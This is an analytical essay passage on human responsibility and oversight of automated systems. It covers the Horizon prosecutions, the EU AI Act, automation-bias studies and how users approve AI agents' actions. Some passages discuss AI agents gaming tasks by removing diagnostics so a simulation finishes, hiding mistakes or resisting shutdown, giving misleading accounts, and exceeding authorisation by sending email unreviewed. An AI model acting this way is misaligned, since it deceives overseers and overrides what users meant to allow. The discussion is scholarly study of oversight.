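In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had not acted on a warning from its own systems, and several executives resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, asked whether people should always have to resign after ignoring such a warning. They could not use their original formula, because a single event has no distribution of outcomes from which to calculate entropy, so they added two measures for such cases.

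The first measure estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. Suppose a bank employee gets an alert about a kind of payment that is fraudulent 20 per cent of the time. With figures from Douer and Meyer's worked example, the alert alone raises the probability of fraud to 72 per cent. The employee has also looked into the payment, and her findings alone would put the probability at 1 per cent. An ideal reasoner who combined both would arrive at 8 per cent. That is much closer to the employee's estimate than to the alert's, and the formula attributes about 79 per cent of the information to her.

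The second measure compares the expected value of her choice with that of the best available one. At 8 per cent, with the example's gains and losses, letting the payment through is the better choice and scores 1, the maximum. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, she made a reasonable decision and was unlucky.

This corrects for the hindsight that Hawley had complained about in the Patriot case. But the scores for worse choices depend on an arbitrary unit. The formula raises *e* to the power of each expected value, and in the example blocking the payment is worth 16 units less, so it scores almost zero. Recording the same sums in units a hundred times larger would reduce the difference to 0.16 and raise the score to 0.85. A court should ask how the expert chose the units before accepting such a score.

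### What a low share leaves open

The measure of reasonableness takes the person's information as given. Ruth is reading her message and has seen no sign of a barrier, so by this measure it is reasonable for her to let the car continue. Her fault is that she didn't look, but to call her negligent we need a standard for what she ought to have known, and neither formula contains one.

Neglect can even reduce a person's share. Suppose Maya stops looking at the parts and accepts whatever the light recommends. Her share falls to zero, the same as that of a colleague who examines every part but whose system is so good that he never has reason to disagree. The formula can't tell the two apart by their decisions alone. It would help to compare Maya's share with the share a careful inspector would have in her job. If the careful inspector's share would be 47 per cent and Maya's is zero, she is probably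 not doing her job. If it would also be close to zero, care makes almost no difference in the job the factory has given her.

The average also does not reflect how much each decision matters. If Maya overrules the light once in 1,000 parts, her share is about 0.01, even if that part would have caused an aircraft to crash.

Douer and Meyer discuss a rival measure by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern that depends on whether someone's action made a difference. It gives a person 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change for her choice to decide the outcome. If Maya has a veto and approves a defective part, N is zero because she could have stopped the part by herself, so she scores 1. Douer and Meyer's formula gives her zero if she always follows the light. They rejected the rival measure because designers need an average over future events with uncertain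 outcomes. But for a particular accident, it matters that one person could have prevented it.

Both measures omit norms, which also affect people's own judgements of blame. Across three studies with 628 participants, *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham) found that people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine. The norms that apply to an operator depend on her duties, which nobody can calculate from a record of outcomes.

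Douer and Meyer are right that a company should not use a person's job title as evidence that she caused a failure. A low share of responsibility is a good reason to doubt that she did and to examine what the designers and managers contributed, but she should still explain her actions. If Maya had a veto, time to use it and a way to check the parts, she can fairly be asked why she approved a defective one. If she had no way to check them, she can say so, and her managers should then explain why they asked for her approval.

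## 2019 onwards: laws on trustworthy systems and human overseers

When a machine's output can send someone to prison or stop their benefits, lawmakers and courts have to decide how far to trust it and who must check it. Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless someone gives them a reason to doubt it. The European Union's 2019 guidelines and 2024 AI Act call for companies to build trustworthy AI systems and for people to oversee them.

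### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to rely on a computer's records had to satisfy section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), they had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to believe the record was inaccurate because someone had misused the computer. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault could not have affected the record.

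In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. It thought most computer errors were either obvious at once or came from data entered wrongly. Parliament agreed, and the courts have since applied a presumption that the computer was operating correctly at the time.

A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it was working. Mason writes in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that the threshold for raising this doubt is low in principle. It can be very high in practice, because the evidence of a fault usually belongs to whoever runs the system.

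In Lee and See's terms, the presumption is trust with almost no specificity, because it applies equally to a shop till and a national accounting network, however often either has failed.

### Horizon

From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran most of the branches as their own businesses, entered each day's transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash they should have. If the cash fell short, the Post Office expected them to pay the difference.

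Jo Hamilton ran a village Post Office branch in Hampshire. By her account, the Post Office's Horizon software showed a shortfall of about £2,000, which doubled while she was following the helpline's instructions. She could recount the cash, but she couldn't inspect the software. The Post Office prosecuted her, and she was convicted of false accounting. The Court of Appeal later quashed her conviction. Courts convicted hundreds of others on evidence from Horizon. In Computer Weekly's *Government calls for expert views on computer evidence*, Hamilton says the accused should not have to prove that the computer wasn't working.

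Fujitsu's engineers could look for bugs and correct them, while sub-postmasters could do neither but had to answer for the results. Their position was worse than that of an operator who fails to monitor a machine, because Hamilton could not have found out what had gone wrong by paying more attention.

Even a fairly reliable system can be poor evidence in such cases. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 branches each submit a monthly account. Staff have stolen money in 10 of them, and the software creates a false shortfall in another 10. The software is right about 99.9 per cent of the accounts, but prosecutors see only the 20 with shortfalls, and half of those belong to innocent people. The Patriot crews had the same problem.

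The government does not think the presumption alone caused these convictions. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which kept sub-postmasters from challenging Horizon effectively. It adds that changing the presumption would not stop anyone from misleading a court. That is true, because a prosecutor willing to hide a list of bugs might also sign a false statement that the system was reliable. But defence lawyers could have questioned that statement, and its signatory would have been accountable for it. Under the presumption, nobody had to state that Horizon was reliable until a defendant had found some reason to doubt it.

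The argument continues over Capture, an earlier Post Office system that branches ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the people prosecuted, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal. The woman convicted had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the outcome.

### Attempts to change the rule

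In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It suggested that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud-detection program, but not evidence that a device merely records, such as a text message or a photograph. This would spare prosecutors from proving that every phone in a case worked. The boundary is awkward, however, because the ministry would also exclude breathalyser readings, even though a breathalyser calculates its result from a measurement and can do so wrongly.

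The consultation closed in April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69, according to *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Parallel Parliament's republished record of the proceedings. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law reform charity JUSTICE, argued that such requirements would matter even more as AI and deepfakes enter the courts.

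Ministers had objected to similar proposals in 2024 because almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence, so changing the burden of proof could cause long delays. Baroness Kidron replied that evidence so pervasive could hardly be allowed to "remain above the law" (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). Her reply shows that the presumption matters, but comparisons with other countries do more to answer the worry about delay. In the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister, which said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered and that German systems must pass formal tests first. He said that criminal justice in these countries had "not ground to a halt" (Parallel Parliament).

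By then, the peers expected the government to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts manage cases, but leave the presumption unchanged. Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked how a defendant could show that a system had gone wrong without proper access to it. The Bill has since become law. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) lists no item on computer evidence, though the committee planned further meetings in July and October.

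Restoring section 69 might not be enough for AI. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a submission to the ministry's consultation, describes both the old section and the presumption as outdated, because police and courts now use systems whose outputs are probabilities. A face recognition program can work exactly as designed and still match the wrong person. A jury would learn little from proof that it was "operating properly" and would need to know how often it makes false matches with pictures as poor as the one in the case.

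### What the EU meant by trustworthy AI

The European Commission's expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. They state that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and list seven requirements, the first of which is human agency and oversight.

The guidelines define trust only briefly, in a glossary, as a set of beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, a willingness to depend on that party in a risky situation, or both. This definition does not distinguish the attitude that Lee and See call trust from the intention that Mayer and colleagues call trust. It also leaves out when trust is warranted, which is what a regulator most needs to know. Even someone who accepts the idea of trusting AI, which Ryan objected to, would struggle to test a system against this definition.

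The word "trustworthy" is similarly ambiguous. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, note that some researchers use it for a system's actual qualities and others for how people perceive the system. A company can improve the perception with a friendlier screen. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that researchers concentrated on technical qualities and often neglected the social setting. A benefits program could therefore pass every technical test and still be unsafe in an office where nobody has time to question it.

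The guidelines also state that systems need more testing and stricter governance when people can exercise less oversight over them. This is sensible if the oversight works, but a company with ineffective oversight could still use an overseer's name on a form as a reason to test less.

### Who owes which duty under the AI Act

The AI Act turned some of these ideas into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, policing and public benefits. Suppose Nadia works for a city in Belgium. A program scores applications for housing benefit and recommends whether to grant them, and she reviews its recommendations. The company that developed the program is its provider, and the city, which uses it, is the deployer. Articles 14 and 26 divide the work between them:

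| Who | Main duties concerning oversight |
|---|---|
| Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Build in suitable safeguards, or specify those the deployer should put in place |
| Deployer | Choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and report serious problems |
| Overseer | No separate duty under these articles, though her employer may give her some |

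Article 14 also requires the provider to make it possible for Nadia to understand what the program can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a recommendation, stop the program, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

This last requirement is unusual because it is meant to correct a habit of mind but places the duty on a software company. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the causes of the bias, which include people's work settings. The company might put a warning on Nadia's screen, but the city decides whether she has two minutes or twenty for each family. Making people aware of the bias is also a modest aim, since explaining it to Skitka's students reduced only their errors of commission.

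For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because two people who don't know each other's answers are less likely to make the same mistake, although both could still defer to the computer. Skitka found that a second person sitting at the same simulator made no difference.

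These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as Nadia's and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until December 2027, the city can appoint Nadia as an overseer without meeting the Act's conditions for her training and authority.

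### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine. Others require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, or that their involvement be meaningful.

Green argues that the evidence doesn't support these policies' assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People often fail to notice an algorithm's mistakes, and when they overrule it they may make the decision worse. A rule that requires oversight can therefore do harm. It lets an agency adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm by promising that a person will catch the errors. When an error gets through, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame that person.

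The second step of the argument resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that here the law helps create it. Nadia did not choose the program or set her own workload, but if she approves a wrongful refusal, her name will be on the file.

An agency can also avoid rules against *solely* automated decisions by adding an employee who clicks "approve". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited this loophole in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender makes the final choice.

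Green would require agencies to provide evidence that human oversight can work, where they usually only promise oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show, from research, that its overseers could do what it expected of them. The public could then review that case before the agency went ahead. This puts the burden of proof on the party that wants to rely on the machine, as section 69 put it on prosecutors.

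His proposal would slow the adoption of good systems as well as bad ones. How much that matters depends on how well overseers perform, which researchers have tested most thoroughly in medicine.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists rated each image on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked. The first ten suggestions were right, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

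| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half the images right when the suggestion was wrong. They would have been excellent overseers by the standards of the AI Act. They had the competence and authority to disagree, and the evidence was on the screen.

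Correct suggestions probably raised the radiologists' accuracy above what they would have managed alone, so the fall in accuracy overstates the harm from wrong ones. The very experienced group had only five members. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have taken less care than they would in a clinic. Still, these limits are unlikely to fully explain such large differences.

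Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias*, distinguish two ways this can happen. In weak automation bias, someone follows the system without looking at evidence that contradicts it, which may be negligent. In strong automation bias, she is aware of the contrary evidence but defers to the system anyway. A radiologist who glances at an image and accepts the suggestion needs a reason to look harder, while one who sees a suspicious shadow but assumes the computer is right needs a reason to trust her own judgement. We can't tell from the accuracy figures which was more common.

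Doctors can also rely too much on chatbots. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* appeared as a preprint and the trial was small, but it suggests that the training the AI Act requires will not be enough by itself.

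Overseers may also lose the skill they need, as Bainbridge predicted. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland where doctors had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload might explain part of the fall.

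Hospitals may still have good reason to use AI. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that screening with AI support detected 29 per cent more cancers than standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. The trial tested how radiologists and a good system worked together on real patients, but not what the radiologists would do if the system started to go wrong, the situation oversight is meant for.

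### Whether explanations help

The AI Act asks providers to help overseers interpret a system's output, partly because an overseer who can see why the system gave an answer might spot a bad reason. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with breathing problems from written cases and X-rays. Without AI, 73 per cent of their diagnoses were right. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models, so that one model might diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Advice from the biased models cut accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

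Some clinicians also saw an explanation, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For a biased model, these could be unrelated to the illness. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls could have been due to chance. The clinicians may not have known what a sensible explanation should look like. A sentence such as "This diagnosis is based mainly on the patient's age" would have been much easier to question.

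Matschak and colleagues' results were mixed, so there is little reason to expect more from explanations in general. But an explanation probably helps when it lets someone check a particular fact quickly. If Nadia's program gives a monthly income of €4,000 as the reason for refusing a family, she can check that figure against their payslips.

### Overseers in public decisions

Another difficulty is that benefits officers and recruiters may share the system's biases. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports that they were as likely to follow an AI system that discriminated as one that was fair, and that their own biases also affected the decisions. An overseer who looks at one application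 at a time may be unable to notice that a system treats women worse than men, since each refusal can seem reasonable by itself. The city could detect this by comparing several thousand of Nadia's cases.

Other evidence is more favourable to human oversight. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused the system to show some wrong scores. The staff had not been told, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

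This was work with real families, so the findings deserve at least as much weight as the laboratory results. Besides the score, the staff had the caller's account and other records about the family.

Officials don't always defer to computers more than to people, either. In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found no sign that participants followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. The last experiment took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm. Those civil servants may therefore have been unusually wary. The result doesn't show that they would catch an algorithm's errors, because people can defer too much to human experts as well.

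Green is therefore right that an agency can't assume oversight will work, but the Allegheny study shows that it sometimes does.

### What an effective overseer needs

Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, defend oversight by setting out what it requires. They propose that an overseer is effective only if she has four things:

- Causal power: Nadia can change the decision or stop the program.
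- Epistemic access: she can find out what she needs to know about the case and the program.
- Self-control: she is able to act on her own judgement, which she may not be at the end of an exhausting shift.
- Fitting intentions: she is trying to prevent harm, and not just to clear her queue.

They argue that the first three amount to the conditions for moral responsibility. So if the city deprives Nadia of the means to oversee the program, it also loses its grounds for blaming her when a wrongful refusal gets through. This answers Green's worry about blame in principle, but in practice a manager may still find it easier to discipline her than to admit that the job was impossible.

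The Act covers these conditions unevenly. It directly addresses causal power, by requiring that overseers be able to override and stop the system, and much of epistemic access. It requires deployers to support their overseers, which might include giving them enough time, but it sets no minimum amount of time. Overseers' intentions depend largely on what the city rewards. If it ranks staff by how many cases they finish, Nadia has a reason to agree with the program, because a refusal takes longer to write up if she overturns it.

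The radiologists in the mammography experiment seem to have met all four conditions reasonably well, yet they still did badly. Either the conditions are not sufficient, or the suggestions weakened the radiologists' access to the evidence by changing what they noticed in the image. If the second explanation is right, the conditions could still be sufficient, but an employer can't verify that they are met by looking at job descriptions and training records.

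Jovchevski and colleagues suggest adding friction, meaning features that make the overseer stop and think. A "reflection machine" shows her questions about her decision, while a "defeater" gives her a reason to doubt the system's recommendation. For example, before Nadia confirms a refusal, the program might display a notice that the applicant's latest payslip is missing from the file. These prompts take time, and if they appear on every case, she will probably learn to click through them.

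Friction also can't make up for an impossible workload. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss reports that Israeli analysts spent only seconds approving some of the targets that an AI system called Lavender had proposed in Gaza. The researchers argue that if the analysts had no reasonable chance to verify a target, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. By the same reasoning, if the city gives Nadia 200 cases a day, the city is mostly responsible for her mistakes.

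The city could test how well she oversees the program by adding invented applications with known errors to her queue and counting how many she catches. The AI Act doesn't explicitly require such a test, but it would provide the kind of evidence Green wants. If she catches 80 per cent of the errors, the city has some basis for relying on her. If she catches only 20 per cent, a family could lose its home because of an error she misses, so the city should first give her more time or better information, or stop using the program.

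## 2023 onwards: AI agents that act for their users

Nadia's program can recommend refusing a family's application, but the refusal takes effect only if she confirms it. From 2023, developers connected language models, the technology behind chatbots, to email accounts, web browsers and payment systems. These AI agents can act on their own conclusions, so a mistake may take effect before anyone has checked it.

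Suppose Omar, the builder, replaces his payment program with an agent that can read his email, pay bills and delete files. A timber supplier sends a reminder about an invoice that Omar disputes, and he tells the agent to "sort it out". A chatbot would have drafted a reply for him to send or discard, but the agent might pay the invoice. Even if it paid the exact amount promptly, Omar would be angry, because he never meant to authorise a payment.

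He therefore has to trust the agent's judgement about what he has allowed it to do, as well as the quality of its work. In *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, Alglave (2026) imagines her grandmother renewing a passport through an AI agent. She asks how her grandmother could trust that the agent had done what it was supposed to do, "and nothing else". Alglave wants limits on delegation, so that filling in a form doesn't expand unnoticed into collecting unrelated data. She also wants a practical way for people to challenge a rejected application and get errors corrected.

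"Nothing else" is hard to put into an instruction, because nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone. Lena, Omar's bookkeeper, would know that "sort it out" didn't cover selling the firm's van to raise the money, but Omar can't assume that the agent would.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

Omar has four common ways to keep control of the agent, and he can combine them:

| Form of control | What Omar does | What he needs |
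|---|---|---|
| Approve each step | Confirms every email, payment and deletion | Constant availability, and attention to each request |
| Approve by category | Lets the agent read files freely but confirms payments | Foresight about which kinds of action are risky |
| Watch and interrupt | Lets the agent work and stops it if something looks wrong | The ability to spot a problem before the agent has finished |
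| Review afterwards | Reads a log in the evening | A log he can understand, and actions he can still undo |

If a user has to approve each step, the agent can do nothing without him, but he could click "approve" without understanding the request, so he may have less control than he seems to. Approving actions by category lets him focus on risky ones, provided he has drawn the categories well. Watching the agent work requires the kind of vigilance that people are bad at, as Bainbridge pointed out. Reviewing its actions afterwards is good enough for a deleted file with a backup, but not for an email that has reached a customer.

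### What programmers approve

Much of the published evidence about approvals comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code writes and runs software. Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

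In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of its users' habits, which The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* says experienced users step in when something seems unusual.

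This looks like a move from approving to supervising, but growing trust is only one possible reason for it. Claude Code's default was to ask about everything, so some users may just have changed a setting they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those for whom the agent has worked well. Interruptions may have risen partly because users who have switched approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step and have to interrupt it instead. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time.

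Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests to carry out individual actions but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. These figures are evidence about how good the approvals were, but they don't prove that users were careless. Most of the commands were probably safe, a plan is easier to judge than a command, and users may have rejected many plans because they preferred another approach.

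Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a dangerous command. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous one, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent of those who saw the dangerous request early refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. By comparison, the students in Skitka's study caught about a third of their aid's wrong instructions.

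At these rates, step-by-step approval is a very time-consuming safeguard. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a user spends five seconds on each request. If she caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, she would answer about 7,350 requests, or about ten hours of work, for each dangerous command she stopped. If she caught 5 per cent, it would take her nearly 28 hours.

Anthropic's alternative is a second program that judges each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, just under 90 per cent.

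Anthropic was defending its decision to make this automatic check the default on several of its plans. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. This also favours the automatic check, but the two groups of users may have been doing different work. A clearly dangerous command is also easier to catch than Omar's disputed invoice, which would look like any other bill. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

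A user who approves fewer actions therefore doesn't necessarily have less control. Someone who clicks through 200 requests can stop any of them but has little idea what they do. She may have more control if she reads the plan, leaves routine commands to an automatic check and watches for trouble. But Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission checks. Users in those sessions do have less control, unless they watch closely or run the agent in an environment where it can do little harm.

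### Delegation regret

Programmers can usually inspect and reverse an agent's changes to their code. Everyday tasks can be less forgiving. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech to do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. The files were realistic inventions, and the agent sent email from a test account. After each task, the students rated it on scales from 1 to 5:

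| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students objected to this, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which people regret that the agent did more than they would have authorised, not that it made a mistake. Eight students had a milder version of this reaction in the planning task, when they were surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file without telling them.

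One student admitted telling the agent to send the email, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. The agent had permission under the literal wording, but the student seems to have meant "send it once I'm happy with it", as people often do when they ask a colleague to send something important. An agent can therefore follow an instruction literally and still exceed what its user meant to authorise.

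The students' ratings show that their trust in the agent varied between tasks, which Lee and See would call functional specificity. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the students calibrated their trust to each task, but the study doesn't show this because it didn't compare their trust with how reliable the agent was at each task.

The stakes alone don't explain the ratings. Submitting the wrong file could lower a student's grade, but few students wanted the agent to ask before checking the files. The agent only named the right file, and the student could look at it before submitting. The email, however, went to a professor, and nobody could take it back. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks also differed in other ways, so the study can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of involving a professor.

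Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and rated the email task after the agent had already surprised them. A version of OpenClaw that showed a draft might have earned much more trust. The email task was also rated the least successful, so some of the lost trust may reflect weaker work. But these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap in the last column, where the email task scored 4.65 and no other task scored above 2.85.

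Fifteen of the 20 students asked for better previews. Anthropic's results suggest that previews would help only if they were rare enough for people to keep reading them. Omar might let his agent search files and draft replies freely, but have it stop before it sends a message, makes a payment or permanently deletes anything. If that still produced 80 requests a day, he would need to narrow the categories, for example by having the agent ask only about payments to new suppliers.

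### Users who hold users responsible

In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 people who often turned to chatbots for emotional support. The participants kept diaries for two weeks and then gave interviews. Of the 24, 21 described themselves as in control of the conversation, and 17 had learned to shape the chatbot's replies, for example by improving their instructions. Many concluded that the user was mainly responsible if something went wrong. One said that "the person who's using the AI is more responsible for the mistake", since nobody had forced that person to trust it.

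Elish described how other people blame the nearest human, but the users in Volpato and colleagues' study blamed people like themselves. The researchers caution that most participants took the question to be about an imaginary user, and might answer differently about harm to themselves. Some participants also complained that AI companies weren't always held responsible.

The participants' reasoning depends on the user having control. A chatbot's user sees each reply and can ignore it, although someone in distress may find that hard. But if a student's agent sends an email before she has read it, she can't be expected to correct it, though she may still be responsible for giving the agent access to her account.

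### Accountability asymmetry

When Omar gives Lena access to the firm's bank account, he knows that she could lose her job or go to prison if she misused it. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that this reason for trust does not apply to AI agents. Engineers can retrain, restrict or shut down an agent after it does harm, but the agent has no career or reputation to protect, so the prospect of these measures does not deter it the way possible dismissal deters Lena. The people and organisations around the agent bear the consequences. DeBardeleben calls this difference between people and agents accountability asymmetry.

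His main example is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. It could make the simulation finish by loosening the accuracy standard or by removing the diagnostic that reveals the fault. Either would complete the task but hide evidence the scientists need. A scientist tempted to do the same would know it might damage her career.

DeBardeleben concludes that trust in an agent must depend on what the agent can change and how hard the change is to undo. A program that only summarises logs needs few safeguards. An agent that can alter a simulation and submit it should have only the permissions its task requires, and should try its changes in a separate copy first. Sensitive changes should require independent approval, and people should be able to reverse them.

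One objection is that autopilots can't be punished either, and we hold their makers and operators responsible instead. DeBardeleben partly agrees. He wants organisations to be liable, but points out that liability mostly takes effect after the harm, and protects people beforehand only if it leads the organisation to install controls. Another objection is that engineers might one day build agents that care about their own future. He replies that such an agent would have a reason to hide its mistakes or resist being switched off, which could make it harder to control.

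The argument may overestimate how much the threat of sanctions improves people's work, since the 1990s experiments on accountability had mixed results. Sanctions probably deter a dishonest bookkeeper more than they help a tired one. The asymmetry should therefore matter more for deliberate shortcuts than for honest mistakes.

His recommendation is sound even if sanctions have little effect, because limits reduce the damage from both kinds of mistake. Suppose Omar's bank lets the agent make at most ten payments a day, of up to £500 each, to suppliers he has already approved. If he has badly misjudged the agent, it can wrongly pay out at most £5,000 a day. He would be wise to set limits for Lena as well, though perhaps higher ones.

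### Agents that account for themselves

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) proposes that agents should take part in accountability themselves, by explaining their actions to people or other agents and demanding explanations in return. The process follows Bovens's pattern of explanation, questions and judgement, and may end in a remedy.

They illustrate this with a fictional earthquake. A robot carrying supplies gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route and meets an obstacle that isn't on its map. It arrives hours late, and the condition of the wounded gets much worse. The human operator asks why the robot didn't request a new map. It answers that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator changes the limit to one hour and tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so they can fly more often.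 A few days later, several drones stop working. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator never asked a maintenance technician about the change.

In Cranefield and Oren's example, the questions reveal a bad rule, and the operator replaces it without needing to punish the robot. They think accountability can control agents as well as help a system learn, but the example mostly shows the learning. DeBardeleben is concerned with deterrence, which comes before the action. The two proposals therefore conflict less than they seem to, since Omar could both limit his agent's spending and require it to explain each payment.

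Cranefield and Oren conflict more with DeBardeleben over sanctions. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals it must answer for, because it will want to avoid sanctions. If DeBardeleben is right, that motive could also lead a capable agent to give a misleading account.

The robots in the example also tell the truth about simple rules. A language model can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with what it did. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, suggests a way to tell such explanations from true ones. Suppose an agent reports that it settled a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. This may be true, but it gives a supervisor nothing to check. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the software that no longer exists, the supervisor can check whether it did. Lumbroso wants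 agents to give, for every consequential choice, a checkable condition under which they would have chosen differently, and to list what they did not verify.

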